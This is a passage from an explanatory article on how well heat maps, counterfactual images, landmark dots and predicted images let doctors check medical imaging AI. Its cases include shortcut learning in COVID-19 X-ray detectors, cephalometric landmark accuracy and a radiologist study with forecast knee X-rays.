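Here x is the patient's X-ray, x′ is one of the negative X-rays, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the blend has moved from x′ towards x. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the same pixel in the negative images and the network responds to the difference.

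Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the side markers, along with arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the public repository. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the only region highlighted. In another, the strongest colour was in the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

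When a heat map highlights the wrong area, the fault can lie with the map or the network, as the comparisons with radiologists' outlines showed. DeGrave and colleagues suspected the network, so they tested whether the maps showed what it relied on. They took 100 X-rays that the network had scored as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels that the map ranked highest with pixels from an average COVID-positive image. This changed the network's score more than replacing the same number of random pixels did, which is some evidence that the maps were accurate. But random pixels are a weak comparison, because they are scattered and seldom cover a whole object such as a letter.

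The edits they made by hand are more convincing. In one experiment they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and changed nothing else. In another they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray up into the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive ones. The scores below are the totals that the network converts into a probability, as in the formula for the knee program.

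| Edit | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray, marker from the negative one | 10.00 | 4.37 | over 99.99% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray, marker from the positive one | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 50% |
| Negative X-ray, shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

A single marker moved the detector's score for the second patient from almost certainly healthy to an even chance of COVID-19. The researchers also made 1,000 random changes of the same size to each image. Judging by the reported significance values, none of these lowered the first patient's score as much as the deliberate edit did, and only four raised the second or third patient's score more. These individual images don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis, and the detector would have classified the first patient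 as positive with either marker.

If a doctor had seen the second patient's heat map after the swap, with red over the letter, she would have had a good reason to ignore the result. Most cases would be less clear. One of the published maps highlights both a marker and the lungs, and a doctor could easily take the red over the lungs as confirmation and overlook the marker. Janizek told the Allen School that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, but a doctor usually sees only her patient's.

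At least one detector of this type, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used these models in patient care, partly because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Shortcuts that have no place on the map

A side marker is an easy shortcut to find because it occupies a small area where no disease could be, but differences in contrast and sharpness are harder to find because they affect the whole image. If one hospital's software makes every X-ray slightly sharper, a network may detect the sharpness in the ribs, the edge of the heart or the lungs. If it does so in the lungs, a heat map would highlight them, just as it would for pneumonia.

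The shoulders in the COVID-19 study illustrate Abgrall and colleagues' warning that a heat map shows which part of an image a model uses, but not what information it takes from that part. The colour over the shoulders could have reflected bone density or the patient's build. Only the experiment of moving them showed that their position mattered.

Researchers can also look for such shortcuts without a heat map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 study, used networks that each test for one property, such as sharpness or contrast. The training images were X-rays with no abnormal findings, taken between 2011 and 2016, so the networks could not have learned signs of COVID-19. If one of them can still separate the positive X-rays in a COVID-19 dataset from the negative ones, the property it tests for must differ between the two groups. The study found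 both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A developer can run this check before training a diagnostic model, but it finds only the properties that someone thought to test.

Some signals are harder to identify, even when researchers know exactly what the network is predicting. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from a scan. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

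The researchers, who included Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner, tried to find where the information was. They tested whether other facts about the patients could explain it, then removed parts of the images. The table shows results for chest X-rays from several datasets.

| Information available to the model | AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body mass index only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
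| Diagnoses only | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | up to 0.65 |
| X-ray without the brightest areas, such as bone | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| X-ray with the heat map's highlighted regions covered | at least 0.67 |

Covering the highlighted regions reduced accuracy, so the maps had marked some of the signal. But no region mattered consistently. When the researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases one square alone predicted race almost as well as the whole image. Networks could also predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues describe the heat maps as "non-contributory".

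Methods such as Occlusion, which covers one area at a time, can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. Suppose two areas each contain enough evidence to give a score of 5, and the network uses whichever is stronger. Covering either one leaves the score at 5, so the heat map gives both an importance of zero, although covering both would remove the evidence. A heat map can therefore be blank or diffuse even when the network is using evidence in the image.

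The study shows that information about race is available to a network, and that a heat map would be a poor way to find out whether the network relied on it. It does not show that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses race. Race may be less visible in other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, predicted age and sex accurately but could not match the accuracy previously reported for race, and its race predictions worked poorly at other institutions. To predict race, the networks seemed to use known differences between the groups of patients as shortcuts.

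### Tests with a planted shortcut

Researchers can't be certain what a network has learned from real data, so they can test explanations by adding a shortcut themselves. They might put a small tag on every training image with a certain diagnosis, confirm that the trained network's answers depend on the tag, and then check whether an explanation reveals it. They also need a second network trained without the tag, because an explanation method that shows a shortcut in every network would be useless.

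*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of this kind on three types of explanation: heat maps; concept activation, which measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept the user has named, such as "tag"; and rankings of the training images by their influence on an answer. All three were ineffective when the user did not already know what the shortcut was, and they did especially badly when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. The heat maps could also wrongly suggest that a network depended on the planted signal.

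Whether the user knows about the shortcut matters. DeGrave and colleagues already suspected that the COVID-19 detectors were recognising datasets, and knew how the collections differed, so they could see red over a marker and recognise what was wrong. A doctor using a finished product rarely knows how its developers assembled the training data, so the results for unknown shortcuts fit her situation better.

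*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the result, claiming in its subtitle that some post hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing explanations of any type, again without telling the user what the shortcut is. The two claims may be less opposed than they sound, because explanations of a normal network and a spoiled one could differ in a way that a computer can measure but a person would miss. A developer could train both networks and use that difference, but a doctor has no clean copy of the network for comparison.

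### Changing the image until the answer changes

A counterfactual image shows a change directly instead of colouring the place where something mattered. To make one, the software commonly looks for a new image x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

distance(x, x′) + λ × error(f(x′), desired answer)

The first part keeps the new image close to the real scan x. The second part pushes the network's answer f(x′) towards the opposite diagnosis, and λ sets the balance between the two. If the software can adjust every pixel separately, it often changes the answer by adding a pattern too faint for anyone to see. Developers therefore tend to move the scan's position in a latent space until the diagnosis changes, then decode the new position into an image. The result should still look like an X-ray, and a doctor can compare it with the original.

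DeGrave and colleagues instead audited the COVID-19 detectors with CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate between two sets of images. One network redraws negative X-rays as positive ones, and another does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish the redrawn images from real ones, which forces the first pair to make them convincing. An X-ray translated there and back must also end up close to the original, which discourages the system from drawing a different patient.

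In the redrawn X-rays, the lungs became more or less opaque on both sides, as expected when adding or removing COVID-19. This suggests that a network could have learned real signs of the disease from the data. But the system also often added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. These images showed how the borders differed, whereas a heat map can only highlight them. DeGrave and Janizek, who were training as both doctors and computer scientists, could compare the changes with what radiologists look for.

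CycleGAN had learned the differences between the two sets of X-rays without using the detectors, so it might have drawn differences that the detectors ignored. When the researchers ran their detectors on the redrawn images, the diagnosis reliably switched, so the images work as counterfactuals. The researchers infer that CycleGAN had altered most of the features that the detectors used, but the switch proves only that it had altered enough of them to change the diagnosis.

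The redrawn X-ray also doesn't show which alteration changed the diagnosis. Suppose the original has a score of −5, and the redrawn version has hazier lungs (which add 1 point), a new marker (6 points) and darker borders (3 points). The new score is 5, and the diagnosis switches to COVID-19. A doctor would probably notice the haze first, because it makes medical sense, but without it the score would be 4 and the diagnosis would still be COVID-19. To learn this she would need to see each change made separately, as the researchers did when they swapped only the markers. That is difficult when a change affects the whole image, because software that alters contrast may also alter how dense the lungs look.

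A counterfactual image is also of little use if nobody can see what changed. The filtered X-rays in the study by Gichoya and colleagues suggest that some changes would be invisible to people, since networks could detect signals in images where the radiologists recognised nothing.

### Removing a shortcut

More recent work tries to correct networks as well as inspect them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) uses interpretability methods to detect shortcuts and the data associated with them, and to reduce the shortcuts' effect. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) benchmarks methods that try to separate disease features from other features inside the network. If the separation works, the diagnosis can depend on the disease features alone.

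The COVID-19 data would be difficult for any such method. One established approach trains a network to discard whatever reveals which dataset an image came from. But when every positive X-ray comes from one source and every negative X-ray from another, the source and the diagnosis are the same information, so the network cannot discard one without losing the other. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing the training X-rays in the same way as those the system will be used on. They also suggest training networks to grade the visible signs of COVID-19 instead of predicting only whether the patient has it.

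## Landmarks on skull X-rays: measurements a doctor can check

Before fitting braces or planning jaw surgery, an orthodontist often X-rays the patient's head from the side. She marks named points on the skull, teeth and soft tissue in the image, then calculates angles and distances that describe how the jaws fit together. Orthodontists have used this technique, cephalometry, since 1931. Marking the points by hand takes 15 to 20 minutes per X-ray, according to *Tracing Like a Clinician* (2026). Software can now place the points in seconds and calculate the same angles.

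Four landmarks define the angles SNA, SNB and ANB. Sella is the centre of the hollow in the skull base that holds the pituitary gland, and nasion is where the nasal bones meet the forehead. A point is the deepest part of the curve at the front of the upper jaw, and B point is its counterpart on the lower jaw. SNA, measured at nasion between the lines to sella and A point, describes how far forward the upper jaw sits. SNB uses B point instead of A point and describes how far forward the lower jaw sits. Subtracting SNB from SNA gives ANB, which describes the mismatch between the jaws and helps the orthodontist assign the patient to a skeletal class.

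### From a probability map to a dot

*Deep Learning Techniques for Automatic Lateral X-ray Cephalometric Landmark Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge in which all ten leading teams used the same basic method. For each landmark, the network scores every pixel. Developers train it by drawing a small blurred spot around the point an expert marked and adjusting the network's weights until its output resembles the spot. Engineers also call this output a heatmap, but it is the network's prediction of where the landmark is, rather than a saliency map that explains some other prediction.

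The software can convert the scores s₁ to sₙ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

It then has to reduce this probability map to a single position. One way is to take the peak, the pixel with the highest probability. Another is soft-argmax, which averages the positions of all the pixels, weighted by their probabilities:

x̂ = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The vertical coordinate works the same way. Suppose three neighbouring pixels at positions 10, 11 and 12 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The peak is at 11, while soft-argmax gives 2 + 5.5 + 3.6 = 11.1. The average can fall between pixels, which helps when the map is coarser than the X-ray. It also moves smoothly as the scores change, so developers can train the network directly on the distance between its point and the expert's, as the winning team did.

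Averaging works badly when the map has two peaks. Suppose the landmark is the root tip of a front tooth, and the network gives a probability of 0.6 to pixel 100, on the correct tip, and 0.4 to pixel 140, on the tip of a neighbouring root. The average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 140 = 116, which is between the two roots, where there may be no anatomy to mark. Taking the peak would put the dot on the correct tip here, but on the wrong tooth if the probabilities were reversed.

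The leading programs also converted each landmark's map into a dot separately. This step did not require the dots to form a possible skull, and Zhang and colleagues found some dots whose relative positions did not fit the anatomy.

### Errors in millimetres

Researchers usually report two measures of accuracy. The mean radial error is the average straight-line distance between the software's points and the experts':

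MRE = (1/N) Σᵢ √(Δxᵢ² + Δyᵢ²)

A dot that is 1.2 mm too far forward and 1.6 mm too low has a radial error of 2 mm. If three dots have errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 5 mm, the mean is also 2 mm, although two of the dots are very good and one is useless. The other measure is the share of points less than 2 mm from the expert's, a limit that orthodontic researchers widely treat as clinically acceptable. The misplaced dot between the two roots would count as a success by this measure, because at a typical 0.1 mm per pixel it is 1.6 mm from the correct tip.

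The challenge, CL-Detection2023, used 600 X-rays from three medical centres, with 38 landmarks on each. On the 150 test images, the winning program had a mean error of 1.518 mm and placed 75.7% of its points within 2 mm. On an average X-ray, about nine of the 38 points were more than 2 mm off. The least accurate landmark was basion, at the base of the skull, where other bones overlap it on the X-ray. Its mean error was 3.1 mm overall but ranged from 1.8 to 3.5 mm between centres. Zhang and colleagues concluded that locating landmarks accurately remained an unsolved problem for seven of them, including A point.

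In the later *CephRes-MHNet*, Jaheen, Hassan and colleagues (2025) report better figures, with a mean error of 1.23 mm and 85.5% of points within 2 mm. They used a different collection of 1,000 X-rays, so some of the improvement may come from easier images. Averages across landmarks can also hide very poor results for single landmarks. In *Tracing Like a Clinician*, the baseline network missed B point by 5.70 mm on average.

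Human experts disagree too, by about 0.9 to 1.4 mm according to the same paper. *Locating Cephalometric X-Ray Landmarks with Foveated Pyramid Attention* (2020) lists the disagreement for individual landmarks alongside its own model's error. Two doctors marked the dataset, and researchers commonly treat the average of their markings as the correct position, as *Feature Aggregation and Refinement Network for 2D Anatomical Landmark Detection* (2021) did. Each doctor's distance from the "correct" point is therefore only half the distance between the two markings, as the third column shows.

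| Landmark | Disagreement between doctors (mm) | Half of it (mm) | Model's mean error (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sella | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Nasion | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| A point | 1.68 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| B point | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

At A point, the model's error against the reference it was trying to match was nearly twice the doctors', although comparing 1.55 with 1.68 makes the model seem slightly better. Using this reference somewhat favours the doctors because their own markings define it, so a third doctor would be a fairer benchmark.

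Zhang and colleagues report expert agreement only as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which was above 0.90 for every landmark. An ICC near 1 means differences between patients are much larger than differences between observers. Landmark positions can vary by centimetres between X-rays, so two experts could disagree by a couple of millimetres and still have an excellent ICC.

### From millimetres to degrees

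An orthodontist uses the angles more than the points, and the same 2 mm error can change an angle a lot or not at all. For a small shift at right angles to the line from nasion, the change is roughly:

change in degrees ≈ 57.3 × shift / distance from nasion

In the example below, A point is 57 mm and B point 95 mm almost straight below nasion, and sella is directly behind it.

| Error of 2 mm | Change in SNA | Change in SNB | Change in ANB |
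|---|---|---|---|
| A point too far forward | +2.0° | 0 | +2.0° |
| A point too low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B point too far forward | 0 | +1.2° | −1.2° |
| Nasion too far forward | −2.0° | −1.2° | −0.8° |

By one common convention, an ANB between 0° and 4° is Class I, a normal relationship between the jaws. A larger angle is Class II, with the lower jaw too far back relative to the upper, and a negative angle is Class III. If the software put A point 2 mm too far forward, a patient with a true ANB of 3° would measure 5° and move from Class I to Class II. The same error would leave a patient with an ANB of 7° in Class II. Two doctors can differ by 1.7 mm at A point, so even without software, a patient near a boundary may change class depending on which doctor marks the X-ray.

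Such misclassifications do occur. Le, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Cephalometric Landmark Detection*, compared a model's classifications on ten X-rays with those of dental residents. The model agreed with the residents on every patient for SNA but only 60% for ANB, the lowest agreement among the eight measurements. ANB depends on both jaw points, so an error in either can change it.

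*Beyond Landmark Error* (Assiri, Alnami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared AI measurements with those of clinicians, and rated only one at low risk of bias, a 2023 study of 84 patients by Lee, Bae and Noh. In that study, the SNB from a commercial program called WebCeph differed from the expert's by only 0.24° on average, but the 95% limits of agreement, the range expected to contain 95% of the differences for individual patients, ran from −4.48° to 4.00°. For ANB the range was 5.8° wide, wider than the whole Class I range in the convention above. None of the four programs tested could replace the expert for all three angles.

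The same program can also do well in one study and badly in another. Assiri and colleagues reviewed one study in which WebCeph's average SNA was 4.7° higher than the experts' and another in which it was within 0.1° of theirs. The two studies used different X-rays and different human tracings, so an accuracy figure from one clinic may not apply at another.

### What the dots show and what they leave out

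If the dot for nasion is on the forehead, a doctor can see that SNA and SNB are wrong. None of the heat maps in the earlier examples let a doctor check the result this directly.

Landmarks at a corner are probably easier for a doctor to check than those along a smooth outline, and the programs in the challenge also did better on them. The landmark called A point is the deepest part of a shallow curve, so a dot slightly too high or low still looks right. The doctor also can't reliably spot an error smaller than the disagreement between experts, which at A point is close to the 2 mm limit.

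A doctor may also approve every landmark and still get an unexpected angle. In one study covered by Assiri and colleagues, the software's angle between the skull base and the lower jaw differed from the manual result by 6.5°, and still by 4.9° after a clinician corrected the landmarks. The software and the clinicians defined the plane of the lower jaw differently. To catch this, a doctor has to see which lines the program draws between the landmarks.

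The measurements don't cover anatomy that has no landmark. A cyst in the jaw could lie between landmarks without changing any measured angle, so a neat set of landmarks is no evidence that the rest of the X-ray is normal.

Unusual anatomy and metal make landmarks even harder to place. Zhang and colleagues show leading programs making large errors where braces, implants or lead shields hid a landmark. Children made up less than 10% of their cases, and the researchers don't know how well the programs would handle a mixture of milk and adult teeth. Studies of commercial software often exclude difficult patients. *Is automatic cephalometric software using artificial intelligence better than orthodontist experts* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) left out people with cleft lip and palate or craniofacial syndromes. Another study in the review by Assiri and colleagues dropped 25 of 433 X-rays because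 the AI could not recognise them or place the landmarks adequately. A clinic would have to deal with those patients, so its error rate would include them.

Software could check whether the landmarks form a plausible shape. Hadzic, Bogensperger and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Anatomical Landmark Localization using DDPMs*, used such a check on artificial hand X-rays they had generated as training data. It compared each arrangement of landmarks with the average arrangement in real hands, and rejected images with six fingers or a very long thumb. In a clinic, a similar check might have caught one of the failures they describe, in which a network trained on about 60 real X-rays put four landmarks more than 20 mm from their correct positions on a hand with a hidden fingertip. But some real patients have six fingers, so the check is better used to flag images for a doctor to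 review than to correct them. Software that automatically moved the landmarks towards the average shape would be least accurate for the patients with the most unusual anatomy.

### When clinicians correct the dots

Several studies have tested whether expert correction makes AI measurements more accurate. In *Agreement of WebCeph-Based Automated and Expert-Adjusted Cephalometric Analyses*, Gürler, Toroglu and Cam (2026) had an orthodontic examiner with ten years' experience review WebCeph's landmarks and move any that were clearly misplaced. Seven of 21 measurements differed significantly from the human tracings before correction and none did afterwards, although some differences remained in individual patients.

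This result probably makes correction look better than it would be in practice. The same examiner had made the manual tracings and could see those measurements while correcting the software's output. The study also excluded X-rays with metal or craniofacial anomalies, and then 13 more with extreme values. Those 13 may have included some of the errors a doctor most needs to catch. WebCeph gave identical measurements when it processed the same images twice, so running it again would not have exposed its mistakes.

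The review by Assiri and colleagues includes a larger study, of 408 X-rays, that found a similar benefit for the jaw angles. The average error in SNA fell from 1.04° to 0.06° after correction. The error in an angle for the lower front teeth fell less, from 2.4° to 1.5°.

Correcting landmarks placed by software is also faster than placing them by hand. In the study by Ye and colleagues, orthodontic residents needed about 75 seconds per X-ray when software had placed the landmarks first, compared with 153 seconds by hand. The study's accuracy figures are for three programs working alone, so they don't show how many errors the residents caught. Some landmarks had many errors. One program placed the tip of the bony spine below the nose within 2 mm in 91% of patients, but another did so in only 35%.

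Le and colleagues tested less experienced users. Twenty final-year dental students marked 41 landmarks on ten X-rays, then marked the same X-rays again a week later with the AI's answers displayed separately.

| Who placed the landmarks | Mean error | Within 2 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 3.72 mm | 47.4% |
| Students with AI | 3.14 mm | 52.7% |
| AI alone | 1.89 mm | 73.2% |

The students would have done much better by copying the software. They changed few of their answers, and some of the small improvement may have come from practice, because the AI-assisted session always came second. Even with the AI's dots in view, they evidently could not tell which of their own points were worse. Checking a landmark takes the same anatomical knowledge as placing one, and experienced orthodontists might have used the AI's answers better.

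### Showing the uncertainty

A single dot looks equally certain whether the probability map behind it has one sharp peak or two distant ones. The software could show the difference, because it has already calculated the map. One measure is the spread of the probabilities around the average position:

σ² = p₁(x₁ − x̂)² + p₂(x₂ − x̂)² + … + pₙ(xₙ − x̂)²

σ is 0.7 pixels (0.07 mm) for the three neighbouring pixels and 19.6 pixels (about 2 mm) for the two roots. A doctor who saw a wide ring or two separate patches would know to check that landmark. The challenge winner's network also estimated a spread for each landmark to help with training, but the challenge scored only the final points.

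A network can put a sharp peak on the wrong tooth, so a narrow spread doesn't prove that a dot is right. Researchers therefore compare uncertainty with actual errors. Schöbs, Swift and Lu (2022) propose a method called Quantile Binning in *Uncertainty Estimation for Heatmap-based Landmark Localization*. It sorts predictions into groups by uncertainty and estimates bounds on the error in each group. Clinicians could then concentrate on the most uncertain group. The method works with any continuous measure of uncertainty, and Schöbs and colleagues found it effective even for landmarks whose position is inherently ambiguous.

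*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction. The simplest form of this method measures the network's errors on X-rays that were not used in training. Suppose there are 99 of these X-rays, and the 95th smallest error for A point is 3.1 mm. A circle of that radius around the network's dot on a new X-ray will then contain the expert's point at least 95% of the time, provided that the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99. More elaborate versions can draw larger regions for difficult images and smaller ones for easy images.

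The 95% is an average over many patients, so the circle may be less reliable for some of them. It may be far too small for someone with an implant if none of the 99 X-rays showed one. The circle is also more useful to an orthodontist if the software converts it into a range for the angle, which is easier to act on. An error of 3.1 mm at A point could change ANB by about 3° in either direction, so a patient measured at 3° might belong in Class I or Class II.

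### When the dots only accompany the result

All of these checks depend on the software calculating its result from the landmarks, as cephalometry software usually does. If an orthodontist drags A point 2 mm backwards, SNA and ANB change on the screen, and she can see how much her correction matters.

As with the knee program's risk score, checking the dots would not verify a skeletal class that the software predicted directly from the pixels. Moving the dot that marks A point would not change that class.

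In some designs, one network produces both the landmarks and the diagnosis from the same internal numbers, so a poor-quality X-ray can spoil both. Misplaced landmarks would then be a reason to distrust the diagnosis, but well-placed ones would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the diagnosis could depend on features unrelated to the landmarks. Developers would have to measure how often both are wrong on the same X-ray.

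If the software allows it, a doctor can do a simple test by moving a dot and seeing how the result changes. Otherwise, the developer has to disclose how the program calculates its answer. The same applies outside orthodontics, for example to the sixteen knee landmarks in a University of Surrey system that also generates predicted future X-rays.

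## Future knee X-rays tested with seven radiologists

A doctor has to judge a predicted X-ray of a knee in eight years' time by how the software made it and how earlier forecasts turned out, because the doctor can't check it at once against a real image, as an orthodontist can with a landmark. *Image prediction of disease progression for osteoarthritis by style-based manifold extrapolation* (Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a system from Aachen, Germany, that generates these future X-rays, and reports a test of whether seven radiologists could predict better with the images than without them.

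### The disease, the grade and the data

In knee osteoarthritis, the cartilage covering the ends of the bones wears away and the bone beneath it changes. No treatment cures it. A reliable forecast could help doctors decide which patients to watch closely and researchers choose participants for drug trials.

An ordinary X-ray doesn't show cartilage, so radiologists infer its loss from a narrowed gap between the bones. They also look for osteophytes (bony spurs) and sclerosis (dense, whiter bone under the joint surface). The Kellgren-Lawrence (KL) grade, which dates from 1957, combines these signs.

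| KL grade | Usual description |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of osteoarthritis |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing, possible osteophytes |
| 2 | Definite osteophytes, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Several osteophytes, definite narrowing, some sclerosis |
| 4 | Large osteophytes, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis and deformed bone |

The lower grades are hard to tell apart. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who present a newer knee forecaster in *CS-LDM*, note that the differences can be subtle and that they depend on the angle of the X-ray and the position of the leg. The grade also doesn't show whether the damage is on the inner or outer side of the joint.

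Han and colleagues used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study. According to *Clinically-Inspired Multi-Agent Transformers for Disease Trajectory Forecasting From Multimodal Data*, it had 4,796 participants, aged 45 to 79, at five centres. The study has knee X-rays from the first visit and from visits up to 96 months later, so researchers can give a program an old X-ray, ask for a forecast, and compare the forecast with what happened to that knee.

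### How the system draws a future knee

Han and colleagues first trained a generative model called StyleGAN to draw knee X-rays. Like CycleGAN, it learns to make convincing images by competing with a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. At this stage it has learned what knees look like but not how a particular knee changes over time.

The software then needs the patient's latent vector, the list of numbers from which the StyleGAN would generate her X-ray. A common method is to start with a guess, generate an image, compare it with the real X-ray, and adjust the numbers until the two are close. The match is rarely exact, so the generated knee may differ slightly from the patient's even before the forecast begins.

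Next, the software searches the records for knees with similar latent vectors and later X-rays. It subtracts each neighbour's earlier vector from its later one to get the change, and adds the average change to the patient's vector:

future vector = patient's vector + average of (neighbour's later vector − neighbour's earlier vector)

It also scales each change to the length of the forecast. If a neighbour's two X-rays were four years apart and the forecast is for eight years, it doubles the change. Finally, the StyleGAN generates an X-ray from the new vector.

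If each knee were described by only two numbers, the patient's knee might be at (3.0, 1.0). One neighbour moved from (2.9, 1.2) to (3.3, 1.0) in four years, a change of (+0.4, −0.2), which doubles to (+0.8, −0.4) over eight. Another moved by (+0.2, 0) in eight years. The average change is (+0.5, −0.2), so the software draws the knee at (3.5, 0.8).

The predicted image therefore shows this patient's knee with changes taken from other patients. The doubling assumes that damage builds up steadily, although a knee can stay the same for years and then deteriorate quickly. The search compares X-rays, so the patient's weight or an old injury affects the forecast only if its effects are visible on the X-ray.

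According to the supplementary results of the 2021 preprint *Image prediction of disease progression by style-based manifold extrapolation*, the system's best-known accuracy figure, an AUC of 0.69, comes from a version that used a single neighbour. Each forecast was therefore one other person's change, adjusted for time, rather than an average of several people's changes.

If the single neighbour bent the knee a little more for the second X-ray, the gap would look different even if the joint had not changed. Subtracting the two vectors can't distinguish this from disease. Averaging over many neighbours would cancel out much of the difference in position, but it might also mix patients who got worse with patients who didn't.

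None of this would be obvious from the finished image. Radiologists can't be counted on to spot synthetic X-rays. ReachMD reports a study of other image generators in which only seven of 17 radiologists noticed without prompting that some of the X-rays were synthetic.

### How well the forecasts identify progression

Han and colleagues counted a knee as a progressor only if its KL grade rose by more than one, so a change from grade 1 to grade 2 did not count. This avoids many disputes over neighbouring grades, but it also treats some real deterioration as stability.

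The system identified progressors with an AUC of 0.69. A conventional classifier, trained directly to predict progression from the first X-ray, had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. On data outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the generative system's AUC was 0.64.

One possible reason for the gap is that progressors are rare, so a conventional classifier has few positive examples to learn from, whereas a StyleGAN can learn about knees from every X-ray in the collection. But 0.52 is also a low score for a directly trained classifier. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* trained a transformer on 5,565 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, together with some clinical data, and reached an AUC of 0.808 for progression within 48 months. On 274 cases from another hospital, the AUC was 0.709. The task was defined differently, covered a shorter period and used more information about each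 patient, so these figures don't show that the transformer would beat the Aachen system. They suggest that direct prediction can work much better than the Aachen comparison implied, and that a useful risk score doesn't require drawing a future image. *Risk Estimation of Knee Osteoarthritis Progression via Predictive Multi-task Modelling* (Butler, Hilton and Carneiro, 2025) describes a Surrey system that also draws future knees, and reports an AUC of 0.71 against the Aachen system's 0.69.

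### The test with 486 knees

Seven radiologists predicted which of 486 knees would progress over eight years, 95 of which did. They had no generated images in one experiment, and in the other they also saw the system's forecast X-ray for each knee. The published article and the preprint give the same sensitivity and specificity. The table adds approximate counts for an average reader, calculated from those percentages.

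| | Without the future image | With the future image |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 42.1% | 51.6% |
| Specificity | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Progressors found, out of 95 | 40 | 49 |
| False alarms among the other 391 knees | 108 | 45 |
| Share of flagged knees that progressed | 27% | 52% |
| Agreement between readers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.278 | 0.484 |

The readers improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. With the images, the average reader wrongly flagged 63 fewer knees and found nine more progressors, but still missed 46. The readers got better at telling progressors from non-progressors, since a reader who had only become more reluctant to flag knees would have found fewer progressors.

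The sample contained a much higher proportion of progressors than the data it came from. According to the preprint's supplement, the whole test set had only 95 progressors, so the researchers must have included all of them and left out many stable knees. This is a sensible way to test sensitivity without asking radiologists to read thousands of X-rays, but it makes a flag look more reliable than it would be in a clinic.

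Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients would progress, and that sensitivity and specificity stayed the same as in the table. A radiologist with the images would find 26 of the 50 and raise 108 false alarms, so about four in five of her flags would be wrong. Without the images she would do worse, finding 21 and raising 263 false alarms.

### Was it the picture or the prediction?

The radiologists who saw a future image also learned the system's prediction, because a much narrower joint gap in that image is a forecast of progression. Han and colleagues did not test the readers with the risk score alone. The improvement might have been just as large if the screen had shown only a number or the words "likely to progress".

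A rough calculation is consistent with the radiologists having copied the forecast. For a yes-or-no answer, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The average reader's AUC was 0.57 without the images and 0.70 with them, almost the same as the software's 0.69. Radiologists who combined their own judgment with the software's might have scored higher. But yes-or-no answers don't record how confident a reader was, so this comparison can't prove that they copied the forecast.

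In the preprint, each radiologist's answers with the images agreed only weakly with their own answers without them, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.22. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and two unrelated sets of answers would give a kappa of 0. The images seem to have largely replaced the readers' earlier opinions. Radiologists can also change their minds between two readings of the same X-ray, which may explain some of the inconsistency, but the study did not include a second unaided reading to measure this.

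So much switching could mean that readers gained nine progressors on balance but also missed some they had first found on their own. If an average reader's second answers were unrelated to her first, she would have newly identified about 28 progressors and dropped about 19. Those 19 patients would be worse off with the software, even though she found more progressors overall. The most senior radiologist's sensitivity was lower with the images than without them.

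*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, a reader study of eye screening, shows how researchers can separate the effects. Six ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina in three tasks: first without AI support, then with the model's predicted class and confidence, and finally with boxes added around the regions that had contributed most to the prediction. Comparing the second and third tasks shows what the boxes added. An equivalent knee study would compare a risk score alone with the same score plus a future image.

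The Aachen test also didn't include any deliberately wrong images. Researchers could show some readers the forecast for a different knee, or a worn joint when the system had predicted no change. A useful display would help the doctor notice the mistake, perhaps because the drawn bone didn't match the current X-ray. If readers followed wrong images as readily as right ones, the images would be causing over-reliance, which other experiments have found with other kinds of AI advice.

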